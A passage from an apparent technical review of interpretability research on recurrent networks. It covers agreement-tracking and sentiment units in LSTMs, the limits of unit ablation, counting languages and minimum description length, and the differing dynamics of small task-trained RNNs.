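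The evidence for unit 1150's role is less direct than that for the number units. When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each unit separately, 1150 did not stand out as 776 and 988 did. This may be because a value of zero pushes the gates neither way, so other inputs could keep them roughly in place. They also switched off the whole group of structure-tracking units and compared the damage with that from 1,000 random groups of the same size. The p-values in the five tests they report ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052, and only one would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. One could test the unit's role more directly with an interchange intervention, replacing its activation at "cars" with its value from just after a verb and checking whether the singular unit loses the number it stores.

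### Units that follow the nearest noun

Neither number unit is needed for a sentence like "The boy probably greets the guy", so other units must carry number too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to decode the subject's number from the rest of the network as it processed the subject. They then applied the probe at later words, in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The probe stayed accurate for a few words but became systematically wrong around the second noun, because the units had switched to encoding that noun's number. Probes on the two number units alone remained accurate throughout.

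The researchers picked out ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Removing any single unit did not clearly lower accuracy on the easy sentences, but removing all ten lowered it significantly more than removing random sets of ten. A search that removed only one unit at a time would therefore have found no units responsible for the simplest kind of agreement, because several units contribute to it.

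Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes outweigh them. They give no count for this, so it is only a promising lead.

### Correcting the state with a probe

A year earlier, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had studied the same LSTM by training separate probes to predict the main verb's number from the hidden state, the memory cells and the gates. A probe on the second layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time for sentences in which the LSTM chose the right verb, and 65% of the time for sentences in which it chose the wrong one.

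They then trained a separate probe for each word position to see when the information went wrong. On the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes already did worse at the subject, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, they did worse than chance.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the long-range units almost always hold the correct grammatical number. But a probe on a whole layer combines evidence from 650 cells, so the more numerous short-range units could outweigh one or two long-range ones. The two studies also used different sentences, and Giulianelli and colleagues did not examine single units.

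To test whether the LSTM uses what the probes read, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject and applied the probes. They measured the error $E$ between the probe's prediction and the correct number, and shifted the activations slightly so as to reduce it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

They did the same to the memory cells and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. Perplexity on a small set of sentences hardly changed.

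The first gain, 7.3 percentage points, amounts to only three of the 41 original sentences. The gain on the nonsense sentences amounts to 18 of 369. The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to improve a language model when the answer is unknown. It tests whether the later steps use the number information along the direction that the probe found, and the result suggests that they do, at least in part. A comparison with equally large shifts in random directions would have made this more certain.

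### Two subjects at once

If an LSTM stores the number of a distant subject in only a few units, it should have trouble with two distant subjects at once. In "The boys that the father near the trees watches know the farmers", the network must keep track of the plural "boys" until "know" and the singular "father" until "watches". The long-range units are already storing the number of "boys" when "father" arrives, and the short-range units will switch to plural at "trees".

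Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues performs better on nested sentences than the English one. In English, the plural verb form is also used for the infinitive and with "I" and "you", so it is far more frequent than the singular.

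They first checked whether Italian networks also rely on a few units. They used the published Italian LSTM and trained 19 more on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. In each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by how much damage removing each one alone caused. Then they removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units lowered average accuracy to chance (50%), and every network reached chance within three. Removing more units lowered the average to about 10%, so the damaged networks were choosing the singular verb nearly every time. All 20 networks had evidently learned to treat the singular as the default and to use a few units to signal the plural.

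In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units. Seven of these networks stored both singular and plural in that one unit, with opposite signs, whereas the English LSTM has a separate unit for each. Gender agreement also depended on very few units. Removing three units lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and to 52% for feminine subjects followed by a masculine noun. Neither gender acted as a default.

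The researchers then tested the published Italian network and 61 Italian psychology students on four kinds of sentence. The table shows how the network and the students did on the verb in bold when the two subjects differed in number. The examples are translations, cut off after the last relevant verb, and each shows only one of the singular and plural combinations.

| Sentence | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
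| The son says that the boy **loves** | almost no errors | few errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy **knows** | almost no errors | few errors |
| The son that the boy **observes** avoids | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on "avoids" |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers **loves** avoids | worse than chance | more errors than on "avoids", slightly better than chance |

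The first two sentences also have two subjects, but the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In recordings, the top number unit stores one number, returns to its baseline and then stores the other. In the nested sentences, it holds the outer subject's number until the outer verb, and the LSTM mostly gets that verb right. In the last sentence, the LSTM usually gives the inner verb the outer subject's number, as the researchers had predicted.

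This is good evidence for their account, because it predicted an unusual failure in advance. A simpler rule, that the LSTM makes every verb agree with the first noun, would explain the last row but not the third, where the LSTM did better than chance. The distinction between long-range and short-range units explains both rows, since "boy" and "observes" are adjacent.

The students read the sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Like the LSTM, they made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is always further from its subject. But separating the inner verb from its subject did not make them significantly more sensitive to the outer subject's number, whereas it had a large effect on the LSTM. The researchers suggest that people may be able to keep track of two distant subjects but not three, which this experiment did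 not test.

The two sets of errors differ slightly, because a network errs by preferring the wrong verb and a person errs by missing a violation. Someone who tends to answer "correct" when unsure will miss more violations, so 50% is not a clear chance level for people. Unlike the LSTM, the students also had 40 practice trials in each session and feedback after every sentence, which may have taught them to watch for number.

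The limit seems to depend on the training text and is not necessarily built into LSTMs. Doubly nested sentences with two distant subjects are rare in Wikipedia. Lakretz and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which networks trained on artificial text with up to five levels of nesting failed only on deeper nesting than they had seen.

### The sentiment unit

Grammatical number has only two values and clear rules, so a claim about sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, was more surprising. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training took about a month.

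To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it on labelled reviews and trained a linear classifier on the values of its memory cells after the last byte. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. Its values for IMDB film reviews fell into two separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit contained almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept.

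Radford and colleagues also fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. With the unit at 1, the network produced texts such as "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, it produced mostly complaints. The control was incomplete, since one negative sample begins "Great little item". They show samples but don't report how often the sentiment matched the unit's setting.

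Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well sentiment can be classified without this unit. They used the weights that Radford and colleagues had released and trained new classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly. The first two datasets contain short film reviews.

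| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The classifier did almost as well without the sentiment unit, and very slightly better on the first dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on that dataset, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit alone. A hundred units can carry more information than one, but a random hundred would rarely include the sentiment unit, so a good deal of information about sentiment must be in other units. The 2017 comparison could not have revealed this, because it showed only that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, which would also be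 true if many of them carried the same information.

These results provide little evidence about whether the LSTM itself needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, but it was still active while the LSTM read the review. At every step its value fed into the gates and new content of all the other units, so some of the sentiment the classifier found in those units may have come from it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, go further than the experiment does when they describe it as showing that ablating the unit has minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. To test the LSTM's own reliance on the unit, one would hold the unit at a fixed value throughout each review and measure the loss on words that depend on sentiment, such as "love" and "return".

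Donnelly and Roegiest also added one word to the end of each test text. When that word was "Wonderful", accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, because the classifier now labelled most negative texts positive. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging the cells over the whole text, instead of using only their final values, almost removed the problem. The final state mostly reflects the sentiment of the most recent words. In this respect, it is more like the short-range number units, which a new noun can overwrite, than the long-range ones.

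*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result for three large language models. It removes a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of units) that separates positive from negative emotion. A sentiment classifier then does much worse, by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions of matched size does not have this effect.

The difference in procedure could explain the contrast. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after removing the unit, so it could learn to use other units. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, the classifier keeps the weights it learned on the intact model and reads the layer from which the direction was removed. A large drop therefore shows that this classifier relied on the direction, but not that the information was unavailable elsewhere or that the language model's own predictions depended on it.

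### How unit ablation can mislead

Zero is an unusual value for some units, and it may not be neutral either. Suppose that a singular unit has an activation of −0.8 after singular subjects and 0 after plural ones. Fixing it at zero puts it in its plural state for every sentence rather than erasing its information. This could also explain why removing unit 988 hurt performance only with singular subjects, since the unit may already be close to zero after plural ones.

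A common remedy is to set the unit to its average value instead of zero. If half the subjects are singular, the average in this example is −0.4, which favours neither singular nor plural. For a unit that moves between −0.8 and 0.8, the average is zero, so the two methods agree. But the average can also be an unusual value if the unit is always near one end of its range or the other. An interchange intervention avoids this by using a value that the unit takes on another sentence, although that value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the state.

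Removing one unit can also have little effect because other units carry the same information, as the ten short-range units showed. Removing several units together helps, but the researcher has to decide which ones. The ranking in the Italian study starts from the damage caused by removing each unit alone, so two units that can each fully compensate for the loss of the other would both rank near the bottom.

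Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar case in networks trained for classification. One group of researchers removed units one at a time and found that those responding selectively to one class were no more important than others. Another group removed many units together and found that the selective ones were mildly useful.

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that switching off a unit, whichever unit is chosen, cannot show whether a network has to develop such a unit in the first place, because the network learned its other weights with that unit present. In earlier work, they penalised networks during training for having units that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did as well without such units, and sometimes better. A similar experiment on agreement could penalise an LSTM for concentrating information about grammatical number in a few units and test whether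 it makes more errors across attractors.

A unit's importance also does not follow from how easy it is to interpret. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a digit classifier in which one unit represents almost only one class, but removing that unit does no more harm than removing others. In language models, however, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

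Testing 1,300 units on many kinds of sentence also makes it more likely that some unit will show a large drop in accuracy by chance. This is not a serious concern for unit 776, because the drop was 44 percentage points and the standard error of the resulting 48% accuracy, measured on 600 sentences, is about two points. It matters more for drops of a few points, especially if the researcher uses the same sentences to select the units with the largest drops and to report their effect.

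Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that several kinds of agreement depend on overlapping sets of units in seven large language models. For each construction, they used half of the sentence pairs to choose the most responsive 1% of units and the other half to measure the effect of removing them.

Removing any 1% of a large model's units can harm it, so the researchers also removed random sets of the same size, drawn with four different seeds. Removing the chosen units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for the random sets. The chosen units also had a larger effect than random ones when the researchers set units to average values instead of zero. But the average drop ranged from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another, so the evidence that these units matter is strong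 for some models and weak for others.

Comparing the chosen units with several random sets from the same model shows whether they are special in that model. Only retraining the network from different starting weights can show whether the same kind of unit would appear again. When Donnelly and Roegiest reproduced the review model, a sentiment unit appeared again, but with its positive and negative values reversed.

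## Counting tasks where near-perfect loss hides a wrong rule

Researchers know the exact rule and the lowest possible loss for artificial languages they define themselves, but not for English text. A common example is $a^nb^n$, which consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where some number of a's comes before the same number of b's. A network that predicts the next symbol can't know how many a's are coming, but after the first b, the string can only continue with b's until there are as many b's as a's, and then end.

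### What long strings contribute to the loss

Suppose that each a is the last one with probability 0.3. After every a, the best possible prediction gives b a probability of 0.3 and another a 0.7, so the expected loss is

$$-0.3 \ln 0.3 - 0.7 \ln 0.7 = 0.611 \text{ nats}$$

A string has 1/0.3, or about 3.33, a's on average, and a perfect network has zero loss on every b after the first. The lowest expected loss is therefore 0.611/0.3, or about 2.04 nats per string.

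Only $0.7^{20}$ of the strings, or 0.08%, have more than 20 a's. If a network handled all shorter strings perfectly but miscounted on every one of these, adding 5 nats of loss each time, its average loss would be about 0.004 nats per string (0.2%) above the minimum. It would still fail on all but 20 of the infinitely many strings in the language.

### How an LSTM cell counts

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav explain how a single memory cell can follow the right rule in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). The input and forget gates both stay at 1, and the new content $g_t$ is 1 for an a and −1 for a b. The usual update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$ then becomes

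$$c_t = c_{t-1} + 1 \ \text{ after an a}, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} - 1 \ \text{ after a b}$$

For aaabbb, the cell takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The rest of the network only has to distinguish zero from a positive number, which is easy because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is 0.76. The gates are also easy to set because any large enough input pushes a sigmoid almost to 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, such a cell could count to about 16.8 million before adding 1 stopped changing the stored number.

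A GRU can't count in this way. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1:

$$h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\tilde{h}_t$$

The state therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the GRU can add new content only by giving up some of the old. It could record the number of a's by halving a unit at each a, but it couldn't double the unit again at each b, because $z_t$ never exceeds 1. It would need a second unit for the b's and would have to compare two numbers that soon become too small to tell apart at finite precision. A GRU can still learn to count up to some limit, but only by holding its gates at exact intermediate values. Plain RNNs with a squashing function have a similar limit. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite-state machines can recognise, which do not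 include $a^nb^n$.

According to Weiss and colleagues, an LSTM with coupled input and forget gates also loses the ability to count without limit. Coupled-gate LSTMs and GRUs did about as well as the standard LSTM in comparisons by Greff and colleagues and by Karpathy and colleagues, probably because this ability gave little or no advantage on those tasks.

### Testing trained networks on longer strings

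Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 10 units, to accept strings of $a^nb^n$ and reject others. The training strings had up to 100 a's, and training continued until held-out accuracy reached 100%. The LSTM then classified new strings correctly up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many.

The GRU accepted strings with an extra b from $n = 39$, well within the training range. Its held-out accuracy was still perfect, probably because the incorrect examples had randomly chosen numbers of a's and b's. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, only about 2% of those examples would have been off by one. On a later test set where the counts differed by only a few symbols, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

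The LSTM failed on long strings because its gates were not fully open. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b. After $n$ of each, $0.01n$ is left over. This is a negligible 0.1 at $n = 10$, but at $n = 100$ it is 1, about as much as the cell subtracts for one b.

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses sequences of brackets, so that the count goes up and down repeatedly. One task has a single kind of bracket. Another mixes two kinds and a third mixes six, but each kind only has to balance separately, so "([)]" is correct. In the last task, every closing bracket must match the most recently opened one, which makes "([)]" wrong and requires the network to remember the order of the open brackets.

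The networks had three to eight units and trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, first on new strings of up to 50 symbols and then on strings of 52 to 100. A string counts as correct only if the network gets the set of possible next symbols right at every step.

| Task | Plain RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 41.9 / 7.2 | 100 / 84.4 | 100 / 100 |
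| Two kinds, counted separately | 55.4 / 2.8 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 100 / 99.4 |
| Six kinds, counted separately | 41.4 / 0.2 | 99.8 / 85.1 | 100 / 98.1 |
| Two kinds, correctly nested | 12.2 / 0.0 | 25.1 / 0.1 | 31.3 / 0.2 |

On the three counting tasks, the GRU and the LSTM perform almost equally well at familiar lengths but clearly differ at longer ones. No network learned the nested task. However, when Suzgun and colleagues had an LSTM predict only the last closing bracket of nested strings, it scored 100%, though its cells appeared to be counting in a complicated way rather than remembering the order of the brackets. This easier test alone would have made the LSTM look competent at the nested language.

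Suzgun and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but strings of 100 symbols cannot establish this. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, found that LSTMs failed on strings much longer than those in training, and that standard training did not saturate their gates. They also found that validation loss was related to performance on long strings, so the loss carries some information about counting.

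Once training has converged, the loss may give little information about the rule a network has learned. For *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber trained LSTMs on $a^nb^nc^n$, the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's and then of c's. Ten runs with different starting weights reached a similar loss, but the shortest string the network got wrong was different in each run.

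### A correct LSTM built by hand

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that the training objective itself causes these failures, because a correct network does not minimise it. The failures could instead be accidents of training that more data or better settings would prevent.

They built an LSTM with three hidden units that uses the counting cell described above and gives the correct probabilities at every step. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The longest string in its training data had 21 a's. The trained network handled every string correctly up to $n = 72$, but from $n = 73$ it accepted strings with one b too few.

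The hand-built and trained networks had the same training loss, 0.358 nats per symbol. In this language, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so no ordinary test set would contain one.

Their accuracy measure can also overstate how many strings the network gets right. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, the trained network scored 77.3%, but this is the share of correct predictions after the first b, where the right prediction is usually another b. A network that always predicted b would score 99.87% without getting a single complete string right. If the trained network fails on every string from $n = 73$ on, it gets fewer than 5% of the strings right.

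To see which networks the objectives favour, Lan and colleagues changed the hand-built network's weights in two random directions and scored the resulting networks. They added common penalties on large weights to the cross-entropy, L1 (the sum of the absolute weights) and L2 (the sum of their squares). With L2, the best-scoring network nearby had an accuracy of 99.87%, the same as always predicting b. With L1, the best-scoring network nearby was still 100% accurate at the weakest penalty but not at the two stronger ones.

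These penalties do conflict with exact counting, which requires saturated gates and therefore large gate inputs. If a penalty holds the input to a forget gate at 5, the gate's value is 0.993, and the cell loses half its content in about 100 steps. But the experiment exaggerates the conflict. Lan and colleagues used weights of 127 to saturate the gates, although an input of about 17 is enough in 32-bit arithmetic. Their penalties were also very strong. Even at the weakest L1 setting, the penalty near the best trained network was more than 40 times the cross-entropy.

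The case against cross-entropy alone is weaker. One network trained without early stopping or a penalty reached a loss of 0.357, slightly below the hand-built network's, but its accuracy was only 65%. However, training strings are a random sample, so the share of a's that come last is not exactly 0.3. A network can lower its loss by matching the sample's share and still count perfectly. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't favour bad counting, but it doesn't reward correct counting at lengths missing from the sample.

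### Minimum description length

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, the minimum description length (MDL), which adds the size of the network's description to its loss:

$$|H| + |D{:}H|$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and the second is the total loss on the training data in bits. The code writes each weight as a fraction, and the number of bits it needs depends on how many binary digits the numerator and denominator have. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.337, or 337/1000, takes 41. L2 would penalise 127 far more heavily than 0.337. Under this scheme, a network should store a precise number only if doing so reduces the loss by more than the extra bits it takes.

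Under this objective, the hand-built LSTM had the lowest score among its neighbours and beat the best trained network, scoring 3,920 against 5,880. This supports the objective less than it seems to, because a random change turns round weights into long fractions, so almost any network with round weights would beat its neighbours, whether or not it counted correctly. The trained network was also not optimised for shorter weights, since Lan and colleagues used MDL only to score the LSTMs, not to train them.

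Actual searches provide better evidence. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to minimise this objective and proved that some of them work for strings of any length. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared the objective with others on six languages. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Each population included one correct network, so the experiment tests whether an objective keeps a correct solution, not whether the search can find one. The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's test loss exceeded the minimum.

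| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds, nested | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best in every row, but it didn't always keep the correct network. For nested brackets, it chose a network that was 252 bits shorter than the correct one but predicted the training data about 9 bits worse. More training strings would reduce the advantage of such a network, because the penalty for prediction errors grows with the data and the length of the network's description does not.

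Abudy and colleagues also started ordinary gradient training from correct networks. Without a penalty, the excess test loss on $a^nb^n$ rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. They treat this as drift away from the correct solution, but we can't tell from the loss whether the network still counts. A network that counts perfectly but puts the chance of a first b at 0.32 instead of 0.30 has an excess loss of 0.15%, while the imaginary network that fails on every string above $n = 20$ has an excess loss of 0.2%. A direct test on long strings would have distinguished the two cases.

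The main practical problem is that MDL does not work with gradient descent, because description length jumps as weights change. Each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. The networks were very small, and nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a language model.

### Length tests since 2025

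McCoy and Griffiths tried to give an LSTM a preference for simple rules by first training it on many artificial languages. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tested the result. The original evaluation used an F-score based on the 25 most frequent strings, so for $a^nb^n$ it did not test any $n$ above 25. Well and colleagues also measured the loss and the largest $n$ for which the LSTM correctly predicted where the string ends. The lowest possible loss was 0.273 nats per symbol.

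| Training strings | Longest $n$ in training | F-score | Test loss | Correct up to $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.327 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.291 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.306 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.296 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 0.295 | 45 |

The F-score reaches its maximum even though the network never learns to count in general. The loss is a better indicator of this failure, since it stays at least 6% above the minimum. But it doesn't rank the networks by how far they can count, because the one with the worst loss counts furthest.

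Modern linear recurrent models have a related weakness with parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A network could solve it by flipping the sign of a stored value at every 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites earlier work showing that linear recurrent networks can't solve parity if their updates have only positive eigenvalues, meaning that they can shrink or stretch the state but never reverse it. Mamba-2 has this limit, but Mamba-3 can also rotate its state, and half a turn reverses the sign. *Mamba-3* (2026) trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. On three formal-language tasks, Mamba-3 had scaled accuracies of 100%, 98.5% and 87.8%, compared with 0.9%, 47.8% and 0.9% for Mamba-2.

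Rotation doesn't solve every task. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), Mamba-3 models had to track the order of five items through 64 rearrangements. Models with two blocks were right at the final step in only 4% to 7% of cases, and models with four blocks in 47% to 62%.

Others are more optimistic about ordinary training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) argues that simple changes to training should extend recurrent models to longer inputs, so researchers can focus on performance at training length. This may be reasonable for language modelling, but performance at training length does not distinguish an exact counter from one that drifts slowly. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports that gradient training recovered exact rules for addition and multiplication when a small network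 controlled an unbounded external memory and the training data were suitable. If this result holds up, changing the objective is not the only way to get exact rules.

### From toy languages to text

Abudy and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they suggest that a network that can't learn a simple formal grammar is unlikely to capture the full structure of natural language. In $a^nb^n$ with a stopping probability of 0.3, long strings are extremely rare, and the strings up to $n = 21$ fit many rules equally well. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber found that LSTMs usually handled longer strings best when all training lengths were equally common. How well a network counts therefore depends partly on the distribution of its training examples, and ordinary text is distributed differently from any of these languages.

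Text also rarely requires exact counting to large numbers. A program may have five or ten levels of open brackets, and a slightly leaky counter is good enough for that depth. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies brackets with a fixed maximum depth, which don't require an unlimited counter. Weiss and colleagues mention that counting could matter in practice for systems that write out parse trees as long strings of brackets, and note that earlier systems of this kind used LSTMs, not GRUs.

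In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct connection by comparing Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet (a linear model that combines a forget gate with the delta rule) and xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. xLSTM could count and track states on sequences much longer than those it was trained on. In language models with 400 million parameters, it also led at writing code by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points when each model had 64 attempts per problem. On general reasoning tests, it led by half a point or less.

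The paper attributes xLSTM's advantage on code to counting and state tracking. This is a plausible guess, because the comparison covers only three architectures, which differ in many other ways. Some of the paper's authors also helped develop xLSTM. A stronger test would change only the part of xLSTM that lets it count, retrain the model, and check whether its lead on code disappears.

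## Small networks that reach the same loss in different ways

Neuroscientists often train small RNNs on tasks from animal experiments, such as comparing two stimuli separated by a delay, and compare the networks' activity with recordings from animals' brains. Researchers can inspect every unit and connection in an RNN, so a trained network can suggest how a brain might solve the task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that researchers have traditionally analysed a single trained network, implicitly assuming that other networks trained on the same task would find similar solutions. The counting networks that reached a similar loss but failed at different string lengths give some reason to doubt this assumption. Small RNNs take so little compute to train that researchers can train thousands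 of them on one task and check whether their solutions are similar.

### Fixed points, line attractors and limit cycles

Researchers usually treat the state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The network's update rule, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, moves the point at each step, and they hold the input constant at $x^*$ to see where the point goes. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so that $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$.

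A network can use fixed points to store one bit. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, trained 50-unit RNNs on a task of this kind, called a flip-flop. A pulse on the "set" input should turn the output high, a pulse on the "reset" input should turn it low, and the output should otherwise stay as it is. A single unit with hand-picked weights can do this:

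$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3s_t - 3r_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $r_t$ are 1 during a set or reset pulse and 0 otherwise. Between pulses, the rule reduces to $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, which has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Suppose the unit is at −0.96, which stands for "low", when a set pulse arrives. The state jumps to 0.80 and then moves to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays until a reset pulse.

Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies a small displacement by the slope of the rule, $2(1 - h^{*2})$. This is about 0.17 at the two outer points, so they are stable and the unit recovers from small disturbances within a few steps. At 0 the slope is 2, so even a tiny displacement grows until the state reaches one of the outer points. In a network with many units, a matrix $J$ of such slopes replaces the single number:

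$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

Displacements from a fixed point shrink in directions where the eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude less than 1 and grow where the magnitude is greater than 1. A fixed point with directions of both kinds is a saddle point.

If an eigenvalue equals 1, a displacement along its eigenvector neither shrinks nor grows. Fixed points can then form a line, called a line attractor if nearby states return to it. A network can store a continuous quantity as a position on this line. The ideal LSTM counting cell is similar, since its value stays where the last symbol left it. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state travels round repeatedly. Networks that produce rhythms need one, but a network could also store a bit by circling one loop for "high" and another for "low".

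### One task, several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with networks of two units and four weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights and found solutions with different dynamics. In one, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In another, it joins a limit cycle that passes near the target, and in a third it passes through the target and then decays to zero. The loss depends only on the state at time 10, so all three can have the same loss.

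They then trained 400 plain RNNs of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. Training stopped once the mean squared error on the training examples reached 0.0001. The last column of the table shows how many of the 400 networks learned the most common types of solution.

| Task | What the network must do | Training range | Common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Receive a "Ready" and a "Set" pulse, wait for the same interval again, then produce a "Go" pulse | Intervals of 20 to 50 steps | Four types, 93% |
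| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was stronger | Strengths of 2 to 10, delays of 5 to 24 steps | Eight types, 69% |
| Interval discrimination | Report which of two intervals was longer | Intervals of 10 to 30 steps | Four types, 88% |

Two networks learned interval reproduction in quite different ways. In the first, the Ready pulse starts the state along a path that ends in a Go pulse. The Set pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on the same path, so that Go comes after the right delay. In the second, the state follows an almost circular path until the Set pulse sends it to a separate region.

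Both networks give correct answers for the intervals they were trained on. Turner and colleagues then tested longer intervals. If Set comes too late, the first network's state reaches the end of its path, and the network produces Go before it has received Set. The second network's circular path is part of a limit cycle, so the network can't distinguish a long wait from one that is one full cycle shorter.

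In delayed discrimination, some networks stored the strength of the first pulse as an approximate fixed point, with a different one for each strength, while others stored it as a limit cycle. Because the delay varied during training, the second pulse could arrive at any point on the cycle, but the limit-cycle networks still compared the two pulses correctly. With stronger pulses and longer delays than in training, these networks' outputs began to oscillate. In interval discrimination, the networks also differed in their activity and their responses to unfamiliar inputs, but the connection between these differences was less clear.

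#### Reducing a network to a graph

To sort 400 networks into types, Turner and colleagues needed a description that would ignore unimportant differences. Listing fixed points would not be enough, because these tasks depend mostly on what the state does on its way to one. They therefore built what they call a reduced-dynamics graph for each network:

1. Run the network without input for much longer than the task requires, until the state nearly stops or enters a cycle.
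2. Go back to points along this path, give the network the pulses that the task allows there, and follow each new path in the same way.
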